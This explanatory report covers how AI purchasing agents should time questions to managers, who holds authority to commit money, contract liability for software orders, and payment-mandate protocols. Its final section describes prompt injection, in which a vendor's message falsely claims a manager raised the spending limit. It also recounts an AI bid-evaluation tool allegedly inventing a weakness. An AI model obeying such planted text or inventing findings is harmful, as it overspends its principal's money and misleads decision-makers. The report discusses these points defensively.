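Wang and colleagues proved that an agent can be better off asking the manager sooner when it has other work to do. If it still has to calculate delivered prices, it can do so while the manager answers, so it loses no time waiting. Searching for the answer instead would take time away from the calculation. An agent that has finished its other work doesn't have this problem, but a search still delays the question, so searching first makes sense only if the search is promising enough.

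In one example, there is a 50% chance that the answer is on record, one search would show whether it is, and the manager is available half the time. An agent with no other work should search first, so the manager has to answer 50% of the time. An agent with one unit of other work left should ask immediately and search only if the manager is away, so the manager has to answer 75% of the time. A company that judges its agents by how rarely they ask would penalise the second agent for making the better choice.

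An agent should also ask early when its work might depend on the answer, because clarification can lose its value as the work proceeds. Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, varied when agents received clarification during long tasks. Clarifying the goal lost nearly all its value once an agent had done 10% of the work, while clarifying an input remained useful until about halfway. Asking later than that left agents worse off than never asking. A purchasing agent that doesn't know whether the plant wants to repair or replace a pump should therefore ask before it collects any quotes, but it can find out the delivery address later.

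### Whose question the manager should answer first

A simple system might score each question by its urgency and the chance of finding the answer on record, then show the manager the question with the highest score. Wang and colleagues proved that no score calculated for each purchase separately can always put the questions in the best order. Their example has three purchases, here called seals, filters and paint. The manager is always available, and each agent lacks only one answer.

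| Purchase | Cost of each period's delay | Chance the answer is on record |
|---|---|---|
| Seals | 4 | 75% |
| Filters | 1 | 10% |
| Paint | 0.5 | 0% |

If only the seals and filters are waiting, the manager should answer about the seals first, for an expected total cost of 6.100 rather than 6.135. If the paint is waiting too, the manager should start with the filters, for an expected total cost of 7.360 rather than 7.650, even though nothing about the seals or filters has changed. Starting with the seals would now probably leave two purchases waiting for the manager. If the manager starts with the filters, the seals agent can search in the meantime and will probably succeed, leaving the manager free to deal with the paint.

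Such reversals are rare. Among 3,942 random sets of three purchases, adding the third reversed the order of the other two in 2.0% of sets and changed the best decision in 0.8%. A company with a few agents loses little by ranking questions with a simple score.

Solving the problem exactly for many purchases takes too much computation, so Wang and colleagues estimate the solution from smaller problems. They calculate the lowest expected cost of each purchase when it has its own manager, then the lowest expected cost of each pair of purchases when they share one. The extra cost of sharing is the pair's price of attention. Suppose two agents can't find their answers on record and have no other work, and delay costs 4 a period for one purchase and 1 for the other. If the manager is available half the time, the less urgent purchase waits two extra periods on average, so the price is 2. The researchers'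 policy adds up these prices across all pairs and uses the total to choose each agent's next action.

### Results from simulated purchases

Wang and colleagues tested the policy on 864 synthetic cases of three or four tasks, small enough for them to calculate the best possible result. It cost an average of 0.07% more than the optimum. They also compared it with simpler policies:

| Policy | Average cost above the optimum | Worst case | Saving from using pairwise prices instead |
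|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise prices | 0.07% | 1.87% | |
| Treat each task as if it had its own manager | 1.24% | 21.0% | 1.1% |
| Always ask, most urgent first | 30.9% | 236.2% | 18.2% |
| Search once, then ask | 43.1% | 138.3% | 28.7% |
| Always ask, in random order | 58.8% | 330.9% | 30.6% |

The savings of 18% to 31% are measured against crude rules, and most of that gain comes from weighing searches against questions sensibly for each purchase. Compared with a policy that does only this, pairwise prices save just 1.1%. Pricing the manager's attention matters more when many agents share one manager. In separate simulations, its advantage over that policy rose from 2.3% with four tasks to 12.1% with 48.

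### Choosing among four suppliers

Wang and colleagues then had AI agents running on OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol carry out the purchases. Each agent had to choose, from four suppliers, the cheapest that could deliver within a time limit it hadn't been given. It separated the current quotes from drafts and outdated offers, then calculated each supplier's delivered price. A search returned six documents, including old revisions, suppliers' recommendations and requirements for other purchases. These documents included the correct limit only if the search succeeded. A scripted manager gave the correct limit when asked.

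The researchers ran ten sets of four purchases in each of four settings. The table gives average costs, where 1 is the cost of delaying one purchase for one period.

| Manager available | Cost of a search | Pairwise prices | Each purchase separately | Always ask | Search once, then ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always | 0.1 | 12.6 | 12.9 | 13.4 | 20.1 |
| Always | 1.5 | 13.4 | 13.4 | 13.4 | 25.3 |
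| 25% of the time | 0.1 | 31.5 | 33.1 | 42.1 | 44.5 |
| 25% of the time | 1.5 | 40.3 | 46.6 | 46.6 | 45.4 |

Attention prices made the most difference when the manager was scarce and searches were expensive. A search had a 24% chance of success, and success saved the agent's own purchase about 4.5, so a search had an expected value of 1.08 but cost 1.5. An agent considering only its own purchase should not have searched. But a successful search also frees the manager to help another agent. If success spares just one other purchase an average wait of four periods, the search is worth 2.04. With pairwise prices, the agents searched 3.6 times per set and asked three questions instead of four.

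The average saving in that setting was 11.2% per set, but it varied so much across the ten sets that the trial alone is weak evidence for it. The mathematical model predicts a saving of 9.4%. The agents chose the right supplier all 640 times, so the differences in cost came from when they searched and asked questions.

Managers often check in and answer several questions at once, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge, rather than answering one per period at random times. A company could have its agents save their questions for two fixed times a day and interrupt only when waiting would cost more than interrupting. Suppose an interruption costs $15 and the next session is four hours away. A glove order that loses $2 an hour would lose $8 by then, so it can wait. An idle pump that loses $6,000 a day would lose $1,000, so its agent should interrupt.

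### When the probabilities or the answers are wrong

The policy requires estimates of how likely a search is to succeed and how often the manager is available. Wang and colleagues tested it with wrong estimates, for example by halving the chance that an answer was on record. The average cost rose to at most 0.74% above the optimum, though in one case it was 10.26% above. When the manager's availability was underestimated, treating each purchase separately worked better on average than the policy.

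If the missing fact is tacit, it was never recorded, so p is zero. An agent that starts by believing p is 80% will waste some searches, but each failure lowers its estimate. With the figures in the search table, it stops after two searches, having lost $6. So the starting estimate can be badly wrong without doing much harm, as long as the agent eventually asks.

A search that only seems to succeed can do more damage than one that clearly fails. An agent might rely on last year's order, which allowed 14 days for delivery, when the plant now needs the part in six. The agents in the supplier trial rejected all 276 sets of documents that lacked the real limit, but their instructions explained exactly which kind of document counted, and few companies label their files so clearly.

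The manager's answers can be wrong too. A busy manager asked for the longest acceptable delivery time may say "ten days" from habit. A buyer who distrusts a vendor but can't explain why may answer the delivery question correctly and never mention the doubt. Overload probably makes these problems worse, and the model omits that effect. Suppose a manager catches 60% of errors when answering 10 questions a day but only 30% when answering 20. If bad orders are equally common in both cases, doubling the number of questions catches no more of them.

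### Gaps the agent doesn't notice

Asking at the right time helps only if the agent knows that something is missing. In the supplier trial, it always knew, because the instructions mentioned a delivery limit and told it not to guess the value. An agent told only to buy the cheapest seals could finish the job without finding out that the plant had a deadline.

In *AM-Bench*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested what agents do about such gaps in 48 computing tasks. They removed different kinds of information and ran five AI models with four sets of supporting software. When the goal was missing, the agents asked for information in 31.8% of runs. When the rules about what the agents were allowed to do were missing, they asked in only 4.9%. They still completed the task in 77.5% of those runs, about as often as with full instructions, but followed the missing rules in 4.7%.

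Although an agent can hardly be blamed for breaking a rule that nobody gave it, the result matters for purchasing because much of what buyers know is also never given to the agent. The agent has to deal with a missing part number because it can't place the order without one, but it can order from a vendor without learning that the supervisor had a bad experience with them. The café agent behaved similarly when it asked for help with tax filings it couldn't complete but signed the electricity contract by itself.

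When newer models have reason to look for gaps, they are better at asking about them. In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) removed three to five essential facts from each of 300 software and database tasks and gave agents a simulated person to ask. In April, leading models solved 75% to 89% of the tasks with full information but only 4% to 24% when they had to decide what to ask. Scale Labs' *HiL-Bench* page now lists Claude Opus 4.6, the best of those models, at 38%, and the newer Muse Wonder 1.0 and Claude Fable 5.2 at almost 80% and 77%.

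These scores don't show that the newer models would notice a supervisor's unspoken doubt. The test's instructions tell agents that a knowledgeable person is available, every missing fact prevents a correct solution, and the person's answers are always right. Scale, the company behind the test, argues that some context will always stay in people's heads and that a reliable agent should know when to stop and ask for it. But when a fact is tacit, the agent may have no sign that it needs to ask. This is the most serious failure among the assumptions in Wang and colleagues' model.

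A company can help an agent notice some gaps in its information by requiring certain facts before an order goes out. For machine parts, the order form might include the latest useful delivery date, whether the plant has a spare, and who last used the vendor. An empty field shows the agent what to search for or ask about.

No form can list every fact that might matter. For a first order from a vendor, or one that risks a large unrecoverable loss, the agent could show the supervisor the draft and ask what might make it a mistake. The agent can ask this without knowing what is missing, and the supervisor gets a chance to mention the swollen seals. Answering takes more thought than approving a price, so the agent should save the question for orders where the answer could be worth the time.

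## Who may commit public money

When an agent stops to ask, someone must have the authority to answer. Governments long ago set rules for which human buyers have that authority, because officials spend other people's money and suppliers have reasons to bribe them. The United States names the people who may commit federal money and gives each written limits. Albania took a different approach in September 2025, when its prime minister announced that an AI system called Diella would be the minister in charge of public tenders.

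### The contracting officer's warrant

The Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) is the rulebook for US federal purchasing. The government began rewriting it in 2025, and virtually all agencies have adopted the new model text as an authorised departure from the old one, according to the law firm Wiley's *FAR Council Begins Rulemaking to Implement FAR Overhaul* (2026). But by 18 September 2026, the government had formally proposed only eight of the 12 planned rules, according to National Law Review's *RFO Round Two*.

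Part 1 of the new text, *FAR Overhaul*, allows only contracting officers to sign, administer or terminate contracts for the government. The agency appoints each officer with a written certificate, usually called a warrant, which states any limits on that person's authority beyond those already in law. Before signing, the officer must check that the contract meets every legal requirement and that the money is available. An agency can end an appointment for poor performance, but it can't do so retroactively to undo contracts the officer has already signed.

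Under the FAR, agencies should give authority for very small purchases to the employees who will use the goods. This puts the decision with the people most likely to know what they need, much as Hayek recommended.

The officer can also appoint a representative to monitor a contractor's work. The representative may inspect, report and keep records, but can't change the price, quality, quantity or delivery date, and can't delegate the role. A representative who exceeds these limits may be personally liable.

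### Deals made by the wrong person

If an engineer at a federal laboratory has no warrant but tells a repair firm to go ahead with an $8,000 pump repair, the agreement is an unauthorised commitment under the FAR. This means an agreement that does not bind the government solely because the person who made it lacked the authority. The rule applies even if the engineer chose a good firm at a good price.

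An authorised official can still approve the deal afterwards, which is called ratification. This power belongs to the head of the contracting activity, who can delegate it no lower than the chief of a contracting office. The official may ratify only if:

- the government has accepted the goods or benefited from the work
- the official has the authority to make such a contract
- the contract would have been proper if a contracting officer had made it
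- a contracting officer finds the price fair and reasonable
- the contracting officer recommends payment and a lawyer agrees
- the money is available now and was available when the engineer made the deal

If the firm had bought parts but not started the repair, the deal would probably fail the first condition. Suppliers can pursue some failed claims through other legal channels, but they carry much of the risk, so they have good reason to ask who holds the warrant before they start work.

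### Work that agencies may not contract out

The FAR also bars agencies from hiring contractors to perform "inherently governmental functions". A 2011 policy letter on govinfo takes its definition from a federal statute, which covers work so closely tied to the public interest that federal employees must do it. In purchasing, the list in Part 7 of the new text, also titled *FAR Overhaul*, includes:

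- deciding what to buy
- approving the criteria for judging bids
- voting on the board that selects a supplier
- awarding the contract
- judging whether its costs are reasonable

The older wording in *Subpart 7.5* (2026), which was still part of the regulation in March, lists the same items. Both versions let contractors help with the technical evaluation of bids. An agency may also let a contractor buy supplies within set price ranges, which is similar to letting an AI agent buy within limits.

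The list restricts contractors and doesn't directly settle what an agency may do with software, so an agency could argue that an AI system is only a tool, like a spreadsheet. But the FAR also directs agencies to consider how far the circumstances restrict the discretion of officials who use a contractor's work, which is a sensible test for AI too. An evaluator with one hour, 20 long bids and an AI ranking of them has little discretion left, even if the evaluator casts the vote.

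### Federal guidance on AI

In April 2025, the White House's Office of Management and Budget issued two memoranda on AI. M-25-22 covers how agencies buy AI, and M-25-21 covers how they use it, so M-25-21 matters more for software that helps choose suppliers. It requires minimum risk practices, including human oversight, for "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions with legal or similarly significant effects. Neither memorandum is a purchasing rule, and Federal News Network's *Lawsuit over Army's use of AI in contract award could increase transparency* reported in August 2026 that no specific acquisition rule governed AI in bid evaluation.

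Few civilian agencies report their use of AI in bid evaluation as high-impact, according to David Timm, a lawyer quoted in Defense One's *Did AI blow a $450M Army contract decision?* (2026). He concludes that agencies either haven't adopted the required practices or haven't disclosed them. Agencies may instead regard the AI's output as advice rather than a principal basis for the decision, though they could say that about almost any tool as long as a person signs the final decision.

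### What federal AI tools do

Three documented tools do quite different parts of the work:

| Tool | What the AI does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| Homeland Security's market research tool | Gathers a list of possible suppliers | Decide which ones to contact |
| An Army drafting tool | Drafts the documents that define a purchase | Move the files into the contract system |
| FAST TRACK, tested by the Army at White Sands | Evaluates bids | Write the official evaluation and choose the winner |

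The market research tool only informs officers' decisions. It searches public databases of contractors and past awards for firms that have worked in a field such as cybersecurity, and officers then call a handful of them. About 200 people used it in a pilot, according to The Business Monthly's *DHS dives in, refines market research approach* (2023). NCMA's *The Birth and Testing of a New AI Tool for Market Research* describes how the tool grew out of earlier software that picked out relevant reports on contractors' past work. A newcomer with no federal record may be harder to find this way, although Homeland Security wanted the tool to help bring in new contractors.

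The Army used its drafting tool for two supply contracts in fiscal 2025. ExecutiveGov's *Army Fast-Tracks Procurement With AI* (2026) quotes an official who wants the tool to fill in the whole solicitation and send the documents straight to the contract file. That would save clerical work but remove a step at which somebody has to handle the documents. The Army would then need to make approval a separate step, because approving the documents is listed as an inherently governmental function.

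### The bids at White Sands

The evaluation tool led to a lawsuit. The Army awarded Southwest Range Services a contract worth about $449 million for support services at White Sands Missile Range. The company's price was $29.4 million higher than that of a rival, TRAX. TRAX alleged that the Army had marked it down for a weakness that an AI system had made up. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which hears complaints from losing bidders, agreed that the weakness was an error but called the error harmless.

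TRAX then sued in the Court of Federal Claims. The Army said an analyst had only been testing FAST TRACK for future use, and the evaluation board had seen one report and found it unusable. Later declarations revealed that reports on TRAX and the winner had also gone to the contracting officer and two board members. The court ordered the Army to add all three reports to the record because officials had considered them, whether or not they relied on them. The reports showed that several passages in the official evaluation of a third bidder matched the AI's text almost sentence for sentence, according to National Law Review's *Government Use of AI to Evaluate Proposals Comes Under Scrutiny*.

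TRAX still lost in September 2026. The evaluations of TRAX and the winner overlapped little with the AI reports, and TRAX couldn't trace any error to the AI. The court expected TRAX to show that the AI had done harm. A lawyer interviewed by Federal News Network had expected that agencies would instead have to prove that a person had meaningfully reviewed the AI's work.

National Law Review's *The AI Paper Trail* explains that the FAR requires the official who picks the winner to use "independent judgment." The Army said this official hadn't used AI. But TRAX argued that the official had simply adopted the board's findings, and at least one of the board's evaluations closely matched AI text. An official's signature identifies who is responsible for a decision but doesn't show whether that person reached it independently.

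The court could compare the texts only because the AI reports still existed. Burr & Forman's *Should the Government Use AI Tools to Evaluate Contract Proposals?* describes another federal solicitation in which an AI tool reviews the bids first and doesn't save its reports. A bidder wrongly eliminated at that stage would have much less evidence to show a court.

### Albania's AI minister

Diella began as a chatbot that helped citizens use Albania's online government services. Before Albania made Diella a minister, Prime Minister Edi Rama said that 95% of public procurement would be AI-powered by 2026, according to Tirfax News. *Albania appoints AI minister to handle tenders* (MercoPress, 2025) reports his promise that Diella would manage and award all public contracts and make the process "100% free of corruption".

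A year later, Diella had almost certainly awarded no contracts. The head of the public procurement agency told the reporting network BIRN that the project was still in development and that officials had only just finished drafting the technical specifications. El País' *Ministra albanesa creada con IA para combatir la corrupción*, which relays that interview, adds that Diella has no staff or budget of its own and that nobody has been named legally responsible for its decisions. Officials presumably still sign the contracts. The opposition has asked the Constitutional Court who would answer for any decisions Diella makes.

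By mid-November 2026, Diella was presenting a new system of centralised purchasing in a video, according to 24 Orë's *Ministrja Diella prezanton modelin e ri të Prokurimeve të Përqendruara*. 24 Orë's *Prokurimet publike me asistent të ri virtual* reports that Rama had also announced a second virtual assistant, Gjoni. According to an undated government notice, the Media and Information Agency's *Inteligjenca artificiale në prokurimet publike*, the economy minister aimed to bring AI into procurement by the following autumn.

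Prosecutors are investigating the state agency that built and runs Diella. They allege that its managers rigged tenders worth tens of millions of euros for a criminal group, apparently in return for bribes. The agency's director has been charged and placed under house arrest. There is no sign that anyone used Diella in the alleged scheme.

### Whether software would stop bribery

The argument for automation is still reasonable. A supplier can't offer software money or a job for its cousin. A program can apply the same criteria to every bid and record each step, which makes favouritism harder to hide. But people choose the criteria, and a small change in them can decide the winner. In this invented tender, each bidder gets a score out of 100 for price and for experience:

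| | Price | Experience | Total if price counts for 60% | Total if price counts for 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bidder X | 90 | 60 | 78 | 75 |
| Bidder Y | 70 | 85 | 76 | 77.5 |

If bidder Y bribes whoever sets the weights, software that applies those weights correctly will still choose Y. Bribing a human evaluator usually affects one tender, while bribing the administrator of a national system could affect every tender it handles. The FAR partly addresses this by letting only federal employees approve the criteria and the award, though they can take bribes too. Bidders could also try to manipulate the model directly, as sellers did in the shopping experiments by rewriting product descriptions.

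Albania provides no evidence on whether AI reduces corruption, because Diella hasn't run the tenders. If the allegations are true, the people who control such a system may be as open to bribes as the officials it replaces.

The evidence that named officials can be held to account is stronger. In 2023, GAO upheld 98 complaints about a $50 billion government technology contract, partly because the agency's records didn't show that it had evaluated the bids reasonably. TRAX forced the Army to produce reports it had wanted to leave out. Albanian prosecutors could charge the head of an agency, whereas charging Diella would achieve nothing. These cases show that people can challenge officials' choices, but not that officials choose better suppliers than software would.

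Officials may also know which local firms do good work, but that familiarity can turn into favouritism. Such knowledge had mixed results in the car-parts experiment, where merchants' judgment helped with growing products but cost money on the rest.

### What a company could copy

The warrant is the easiest part to copy. The pump-seal factory could turn its delegation of authority into a single page for each buyer and each AI agent, with an expiry date. An agent's page should also name the manager who answers for its orders. It should forbid the agent to pass its authority to another agent, just as contracting officers' representatives are forbidden to pass on theirs.

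A spending limit should cover a contract's whole term, as the café's electricity contract showed. The FAR also counts any optional extensions. Under that rule, a $900-a-month service contract with a one-year term and two optional years counts as $32,400, so an agent with a $15,000 limit couldn't sign it, even though the first year costs only $10,800.

A short ratification form would help when someone exceeds their authority. A manager who could have approved the purchase would check the price, decide whether the company would have wanted the deal, and record what went wrong. Unlike the government, a company may have to honour the order even if the manager refuses to ratify it. If an agent needs ratification five times in a month, its limits or instructions probably need changing.

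Storing the agent's comparison with each order costs almost nothing and lets the company check later whether the buyer did more than copy it. The company can skip the evaluation boards, the formal complaints from losing bidders and the lawyer's agreement on every ratification. Much of that process exists because the government owes every bidder fair treatment, and it would cost far more than a mistake on a $600 order of gloves.

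## Who is bound when software buys

The US government can usually refuse to honour a deal that an official made without a contracting warrant. But if a private company's AI agent sends an order that nobody intended, the vendor can usually hold the company to it. An internal spending limit protects the company only if it blocks the order or the vendor knew about the limit.

### Contracts that nobody reviewed

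American law allowed software to form contracts long before AI agents existed. Section 14 of the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model text that states enact as their own law, covers contracts between two "electronic agents". Minnesota's version, in the Minnesota Revisor of Statutes' *Automated Transactions*, lets these programs form a contract even if no individual knew what they did or reviewed the terms. Every state except New York has adopted the act, according to the law firm Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*.

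The federal E-SIGN Act of 2000 applies a similar rule to interstate commerce, including in New York. Its definition of an electronic agent, in the U.S. Code's *Title 15—Commerce and Trade*, covers any program that starts an action or responds to records without a person reviewing it at the time. Both a stock system with a fixed reorder rule and an AI agent that negotiates by email meet that definition.

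These laws remove only the objection that no person looked at the deal. Whether there was an offer and an acceptance, and on what terms, still depends on ordinary contract law. E-SIGN, as published on the legal publisher Justia's site, also requires the electronic agent's action to be "legally attributable to the person to be bound", but that provision doesn't explain when an action meets this condition.

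The Model Law on Automated Contracting, adopted in 2024 by the UN's trade law commission (UNCITRAL, 2025), gives fuller rules for deciding whose action it is when an automated system acts. If the buyer and vendor have agreed on how to decide this, their agreement applies. Otherwise, the action belongs to whoever used the system to take it, and an unexpected result alone doesn't change this. Relevant facts include who deployed the system, who controlled its settings and who benefited. The user doesn't have to know about each step the system takes. The Model Law is a template and has no legal force until a country enacts it.

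### Why the software is not a legal agent

A person acting as a company's legal agent can bind it through actual or apparent authority. Actual authority comes from what the company has told the agent, or reasonably led the agent to believe, about what the agent may do. Apparent authority comes from what the company has led the other party to believe about this. Suppose the pump-seal factory gives a buyer the title of purchasing manager, privately limits her to $10,000 and has paid for her larger orders before. If she signs a $15,000 order with a vendor who doesn't know about the limit, the factory probably has to honour it. If the vendor had the limit in writing, the factory probably doesn't have to.

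Legal agency is a relationship between persons, in which the agent agrees to act for someone else and owes them duties. An AI agent is not an agent in this sense. Software can't agree to anything in law, and a vendor can't sue it. UNCITRAL treats automated systems as tools with no will or legal personality of their own. In a 2025 discussion paper, the Law Commission of England and Wales raised legal personality for some AI systems as a possible future reform, but did not recommend it.

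If anything, this leaves a company more exposed. When a human agent exceeds both actual and apparent authority, the company can disown the deal, and the vendor may have a claim against the agent. With software, the vendor has no separate agent to pursue, so legal responsibility falls on whoever deployed it. Apparent authority is still a useful comparison, because a court deciding whether a vendor can rely on an order will probably ask what the vendor could reasonably believe.

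Agency law also matters when it is unclear who deployed the software. A warehouse worker might set up an AI agent on a personal account and have it order $30,000 of shelving in the company's name. The company would then have a better defence, which would depend on whether the worker had authority to place the order. The Model Law leaves that question to existing agency law.

Air Canada's website chatbot wrongly told a customer that he could claim a bereavement discount after his trip. In the resulting case, *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. A small-claims tribunal in British Columbia rejected this argument and ordered the airline to pay the customer about C$800.

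The case is only an analogy for purchasing. The claim was for careless misinformation, the chatbot hadn't bought anything, and the decision doesn't bind other courts. But a company that blamed its purchasing agent for an unwanted order would make much the same argument as the defendant did.

### An order for 5,000 seals instead of 500

Suppose the factory's agent is supposed to order 500 seals from vendor B at $19.50 each, delivered, but enters 5,000, so the bill is $97,500 instead of $9,750. The vendor, which has never dealt with the factory and regularly sells this standard seal in large lots, accepts within a minute. The agent's instructions contain a $10,000 limit, but the vendor has never seen it.

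| The factory's argument | Likely result |
|---|---|
| Nobody reviewed the order | Fails, because the law doesn't require a review |
| The software did something unexpected | Fails by itself, because the factory deployed it |
| The order broke the $10,000 limit | Fails, because the vendor didn't know of the limit |
| The quantity was a mistake | Probably fails, because the vendor had no reason to suspect one |

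The last argument is the strongest. American courts sometimes release a party from a contract because of a mistake that the other side didn't share. The party usually has to show that the other side had reason to know of the mistake, or that enforcing the contract would be unconscionable. The party also must not have taken on the risk of the mistake. The factory let software place orders unreviewed, so a court may well decide that it took this risk. The expense of an order ten times too large is unlikely, on its own, to make enforcement unconscionable.

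An optional article of the Model Law prevents the vendor from relying on an order if the buyer could not reasonably have expected it and the vendor knew, or should have known, that the buyer didn't expect it. The factory can't satisfy the second condition. It might satisfy the first, though the vendor could reply that anyone who uses an AI agent should expect some errors.

The result could change if the factory had ordered exactly 500 seals every quarter for five years, or if a note on the order said "one box of 500". The vendor would then have had reason to question the order. But if only the vendor's software handled it, it is hard to say what the vendor knew. UNCITRAL considered a rule on this and left the question to judges.

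In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), Singapore's Court of Appeal considered a dispute over trading programs that had exchanged cryptocurrencies at about 250 times the market rate. The court looked at what the programmer knew when writing the program and refused to treat the trades as void for mistake. That test suits programs that follow fixed rules, but it is harder to apply to an AI agent, whose developer may have had no particular order or price in mind.

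A regular customer can avoid much of this uncertainty by agreeing on a checking procedure with the vendor. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a side that follows an agreed procedure for catching errors can undo an error that the other side would have caught by following it too. The factory's supply contract could require the vendor to get a reply from a named buyer before accepting any order above 1,000 seals. If the vendor shipped 5,000 without that reply, the factory would have a strong defence.

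Without such a clause, the factory should phone the vendor immediately. If the vendor hasn't accepted the order yet, the factory can usually withdraw it. If the vendor has accepted, the factory can still ask to cancel the 4,500 extra seals, which cost $87,750. If the seals are a standard product on which the vendor makes a 20% profit, the vendor would lose about $17,550 and may settle for less to gain a customer. If the vendor has already made the seals to the factory's own design and can't sell them elsewhere, the factory may owe nearly the whole price. The factory might have a claim against the company that supplied the AI agent, but software contracts often cap such claims.

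Therefore, once the order has gone out, the $10,000 limit doesn't reduce the bill, though it may help the factory decide who was at fault internally. If the ordering system had enforced the limit, it would have rejected the $97,500 order. The system also needs a quantity limit to catch the same mistake on cheap parts, since 5,000 washers at ten cents each cost only $500.

### What a person signs under Google's protocol

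A vendor can take a buyer's limits into account only if it can see them. The buyer can show them in a spending mandate, a signed, machine-readable statement of what an agent may buy, from whom and up to what amount. Google announced a standard for these mandates, the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), in September 2025. IBM's *AI gets a wallet* describes the original design, in which an "intent mandate" recorded the shopper's request and a "cart mandate" recorded the exact item and price. In April 2026, Google donated the protocol to the FIDO Alliance, an industry group that develops login standards. Google also released version 0.2, which added support for payments made while the person is away.

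AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol* sets out the current version, which uses separate mandates for the purchase and the payment. The checkout mandate covers the items and goes to the vendor. The payment mandate covers the amount and the payee, and goes to the firms that handle the money. According to UCP's *AP2 Mandates*, part of a related shopping standard, the checkout mandate protects the business and the payment mandate protects the funds.

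When the person is present, the agent fills a cart and the vendor signs it as a promise to supply those goods at that price. A "trusted surface", meaning a screen that no AI model controls, then shows the person the cart. The person approves it, for example with a fingerprint, which signs the checkout mandate and the payment mandate. The agent sends the payment mandate to the firm that holds the card details and receives a token for that purchase. It then sends the token and the checkout mandate to the vendor, which checks that the cart hasn't changed.

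If the person will be away, they sign a set of limits instead of a finished cart. The limits name the agent's digital key, so other software can't use them. Later, the agent fills a cart, signs the purchase with its own key and presents it with the person's limits. The vendor and the payment firms each check the limits that apply to them. A vendor that isn't sure its product fits the request can require the person to come back and confirm.

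For the seals, a buyer might sign these limits:

| Limit | Who checks it | Result for 5,000 seals |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly 500 of this part | Vendor | Rejected |
| Vendor A or B only | Vendor and payment firms | Accepted |
| No more than $10,000 | Payment firms | Rejected |

The quantity limit also changes the legal position, because a vendor that received a mandate for 500 seals could hardly claim it had no reason to question an order for 5,000. The dollar limit is in the payment mandate, which the vendor normally doesn't need to see, so the buyer can keep that limit private in a negotiation.

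The protocol fits card purchases better than ordinary business orders. It began with card payments, and its documentation lists bank transfers as future work. When a vendor ships on credit, a payment mandate could block the later transfer but not cancel the debt. For these orders, the check has to happen before the purchase order goes out.

### Mastercard's and Visa's schemes

Mastercard and Google developed a related system, Verifiable Intent, which Mastercard has also contributed to FIDO. FIDO's chief technology officer, Nishant Kaushik, says AP2 standardises how people define and communicate consent, while Verifiable Intent standardises the evidence of that consent. The evidence format also works with other protocols. Mastercard's chief digital officer, quoted in Help Net Security's *FIDO Alliance wants to keep AI agents from going rogue* (2026), calls the result "a shared record of user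 intent" for the whole payments industry.

Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol instead helps a vendor's website distinguish an approved agent from a malicious bot. It does little to show whether a particular purchase is within someone's limits. The schemes may converge, as members from Visa and Mastercard chair FIDO's payments group. McConvey (2026), in *Ant International, Visa, Mastercard work to make agentic protocols interoperable*, also reports that the two companies are working with the payments firm Ant International to connect their protocols.

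### What a mandate proves

In a dispute, the mandates and receipts together can show what the agent bought, from whom and for how much. The timestamp required on every receipt can show when. AP2 leaves the rules for resolving disputes to others, so a mandate is evidence of what happened but doesn't determine who pays.

The proof of consent depends on whose key signed the mandate. The person can sign with their own key, or the company that provides the agent can sign with its key to vouch that the person approved. In the second case, a court or bank has to trust the provider's software and records as well as the signature.

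Neither kind of signature proves that the person was authorized to spend the company's money. A supervisor with a $1,000 limit can sign a technically valid mandate for $50,000. The company has to connect the signing screen to its delegation of authority, so that it blocks any mandate above the signer's approval limit.

A mandate also can't show that a vendor is reliable or a purchase sensible. The vendor's signature proves that it offered those seals at that price, but not that they will withstand hot caustic solution. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* acknowledges that an attacker may trick an agent into choosing a bad product, and relies on the limits to cap the loss. A supervisor who distrusts a vendor can at least leave it off the list of permitted vendors without explaining why, which puts some tacit knowledge to use.

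### Keeping the limit outside the agent

The AP2 documentation assumes that developers can't prevent prompt injection, the planting of instructions in text a model reads. It therefore treats every AI model as a potential attacker and requires ordinary code to do the checking. A company should make the same assumption about its own agent. A spending limit in the agent's instructions is text to the model, just like a vendor's message claiming that a manager has raised the limit, so the message could lead the agent to overspend. The message can't affect a program that only compares a $97,500 purchase with a $10,000 limit.

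This works only if the agent can't get around the program. The ordering system, not the agent, should hold the card details and the passwords to vendors' websites. Email is harder to control, because an agent that writes "we accept your quote for 5,000" may form a contract without using the ordering system. The company can hold back messages that accept a quote until the ordering system has approved them. It can also tell its vendors in writing that it accepts quotes only through numbered purchase orders. A vendor with this notice would find it much harder to rely on an emailed acceptance.

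Repeated orders need a separate check. AP2 forbids an agent from signing overlapping purchases under one mandate, but it permits payment firms to reject them without requiring them to. Protection against a manipulated agent therefore depends partly on the agent's own software. A total budget works only if something outside the agent adds up the purchases. The company's ordering system is the best place to do this, because each payment firm sees only the orders it handles.

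Even ordinary code can enforce the wrong limit. The AP2 documentation defines the maximum for a single payment in cents, yet one example gives it as 100.50, and the example of a total budget appears to be in dollars. A programmer who confuses the two units could turn a $10,000 limit into $100, which someone would soon notice, or into $1 million, which might go unnoticed until the agent made a large mistake. Before giving an agent real money, the company should submit a test order just above the limit and make sure the system rejects it.
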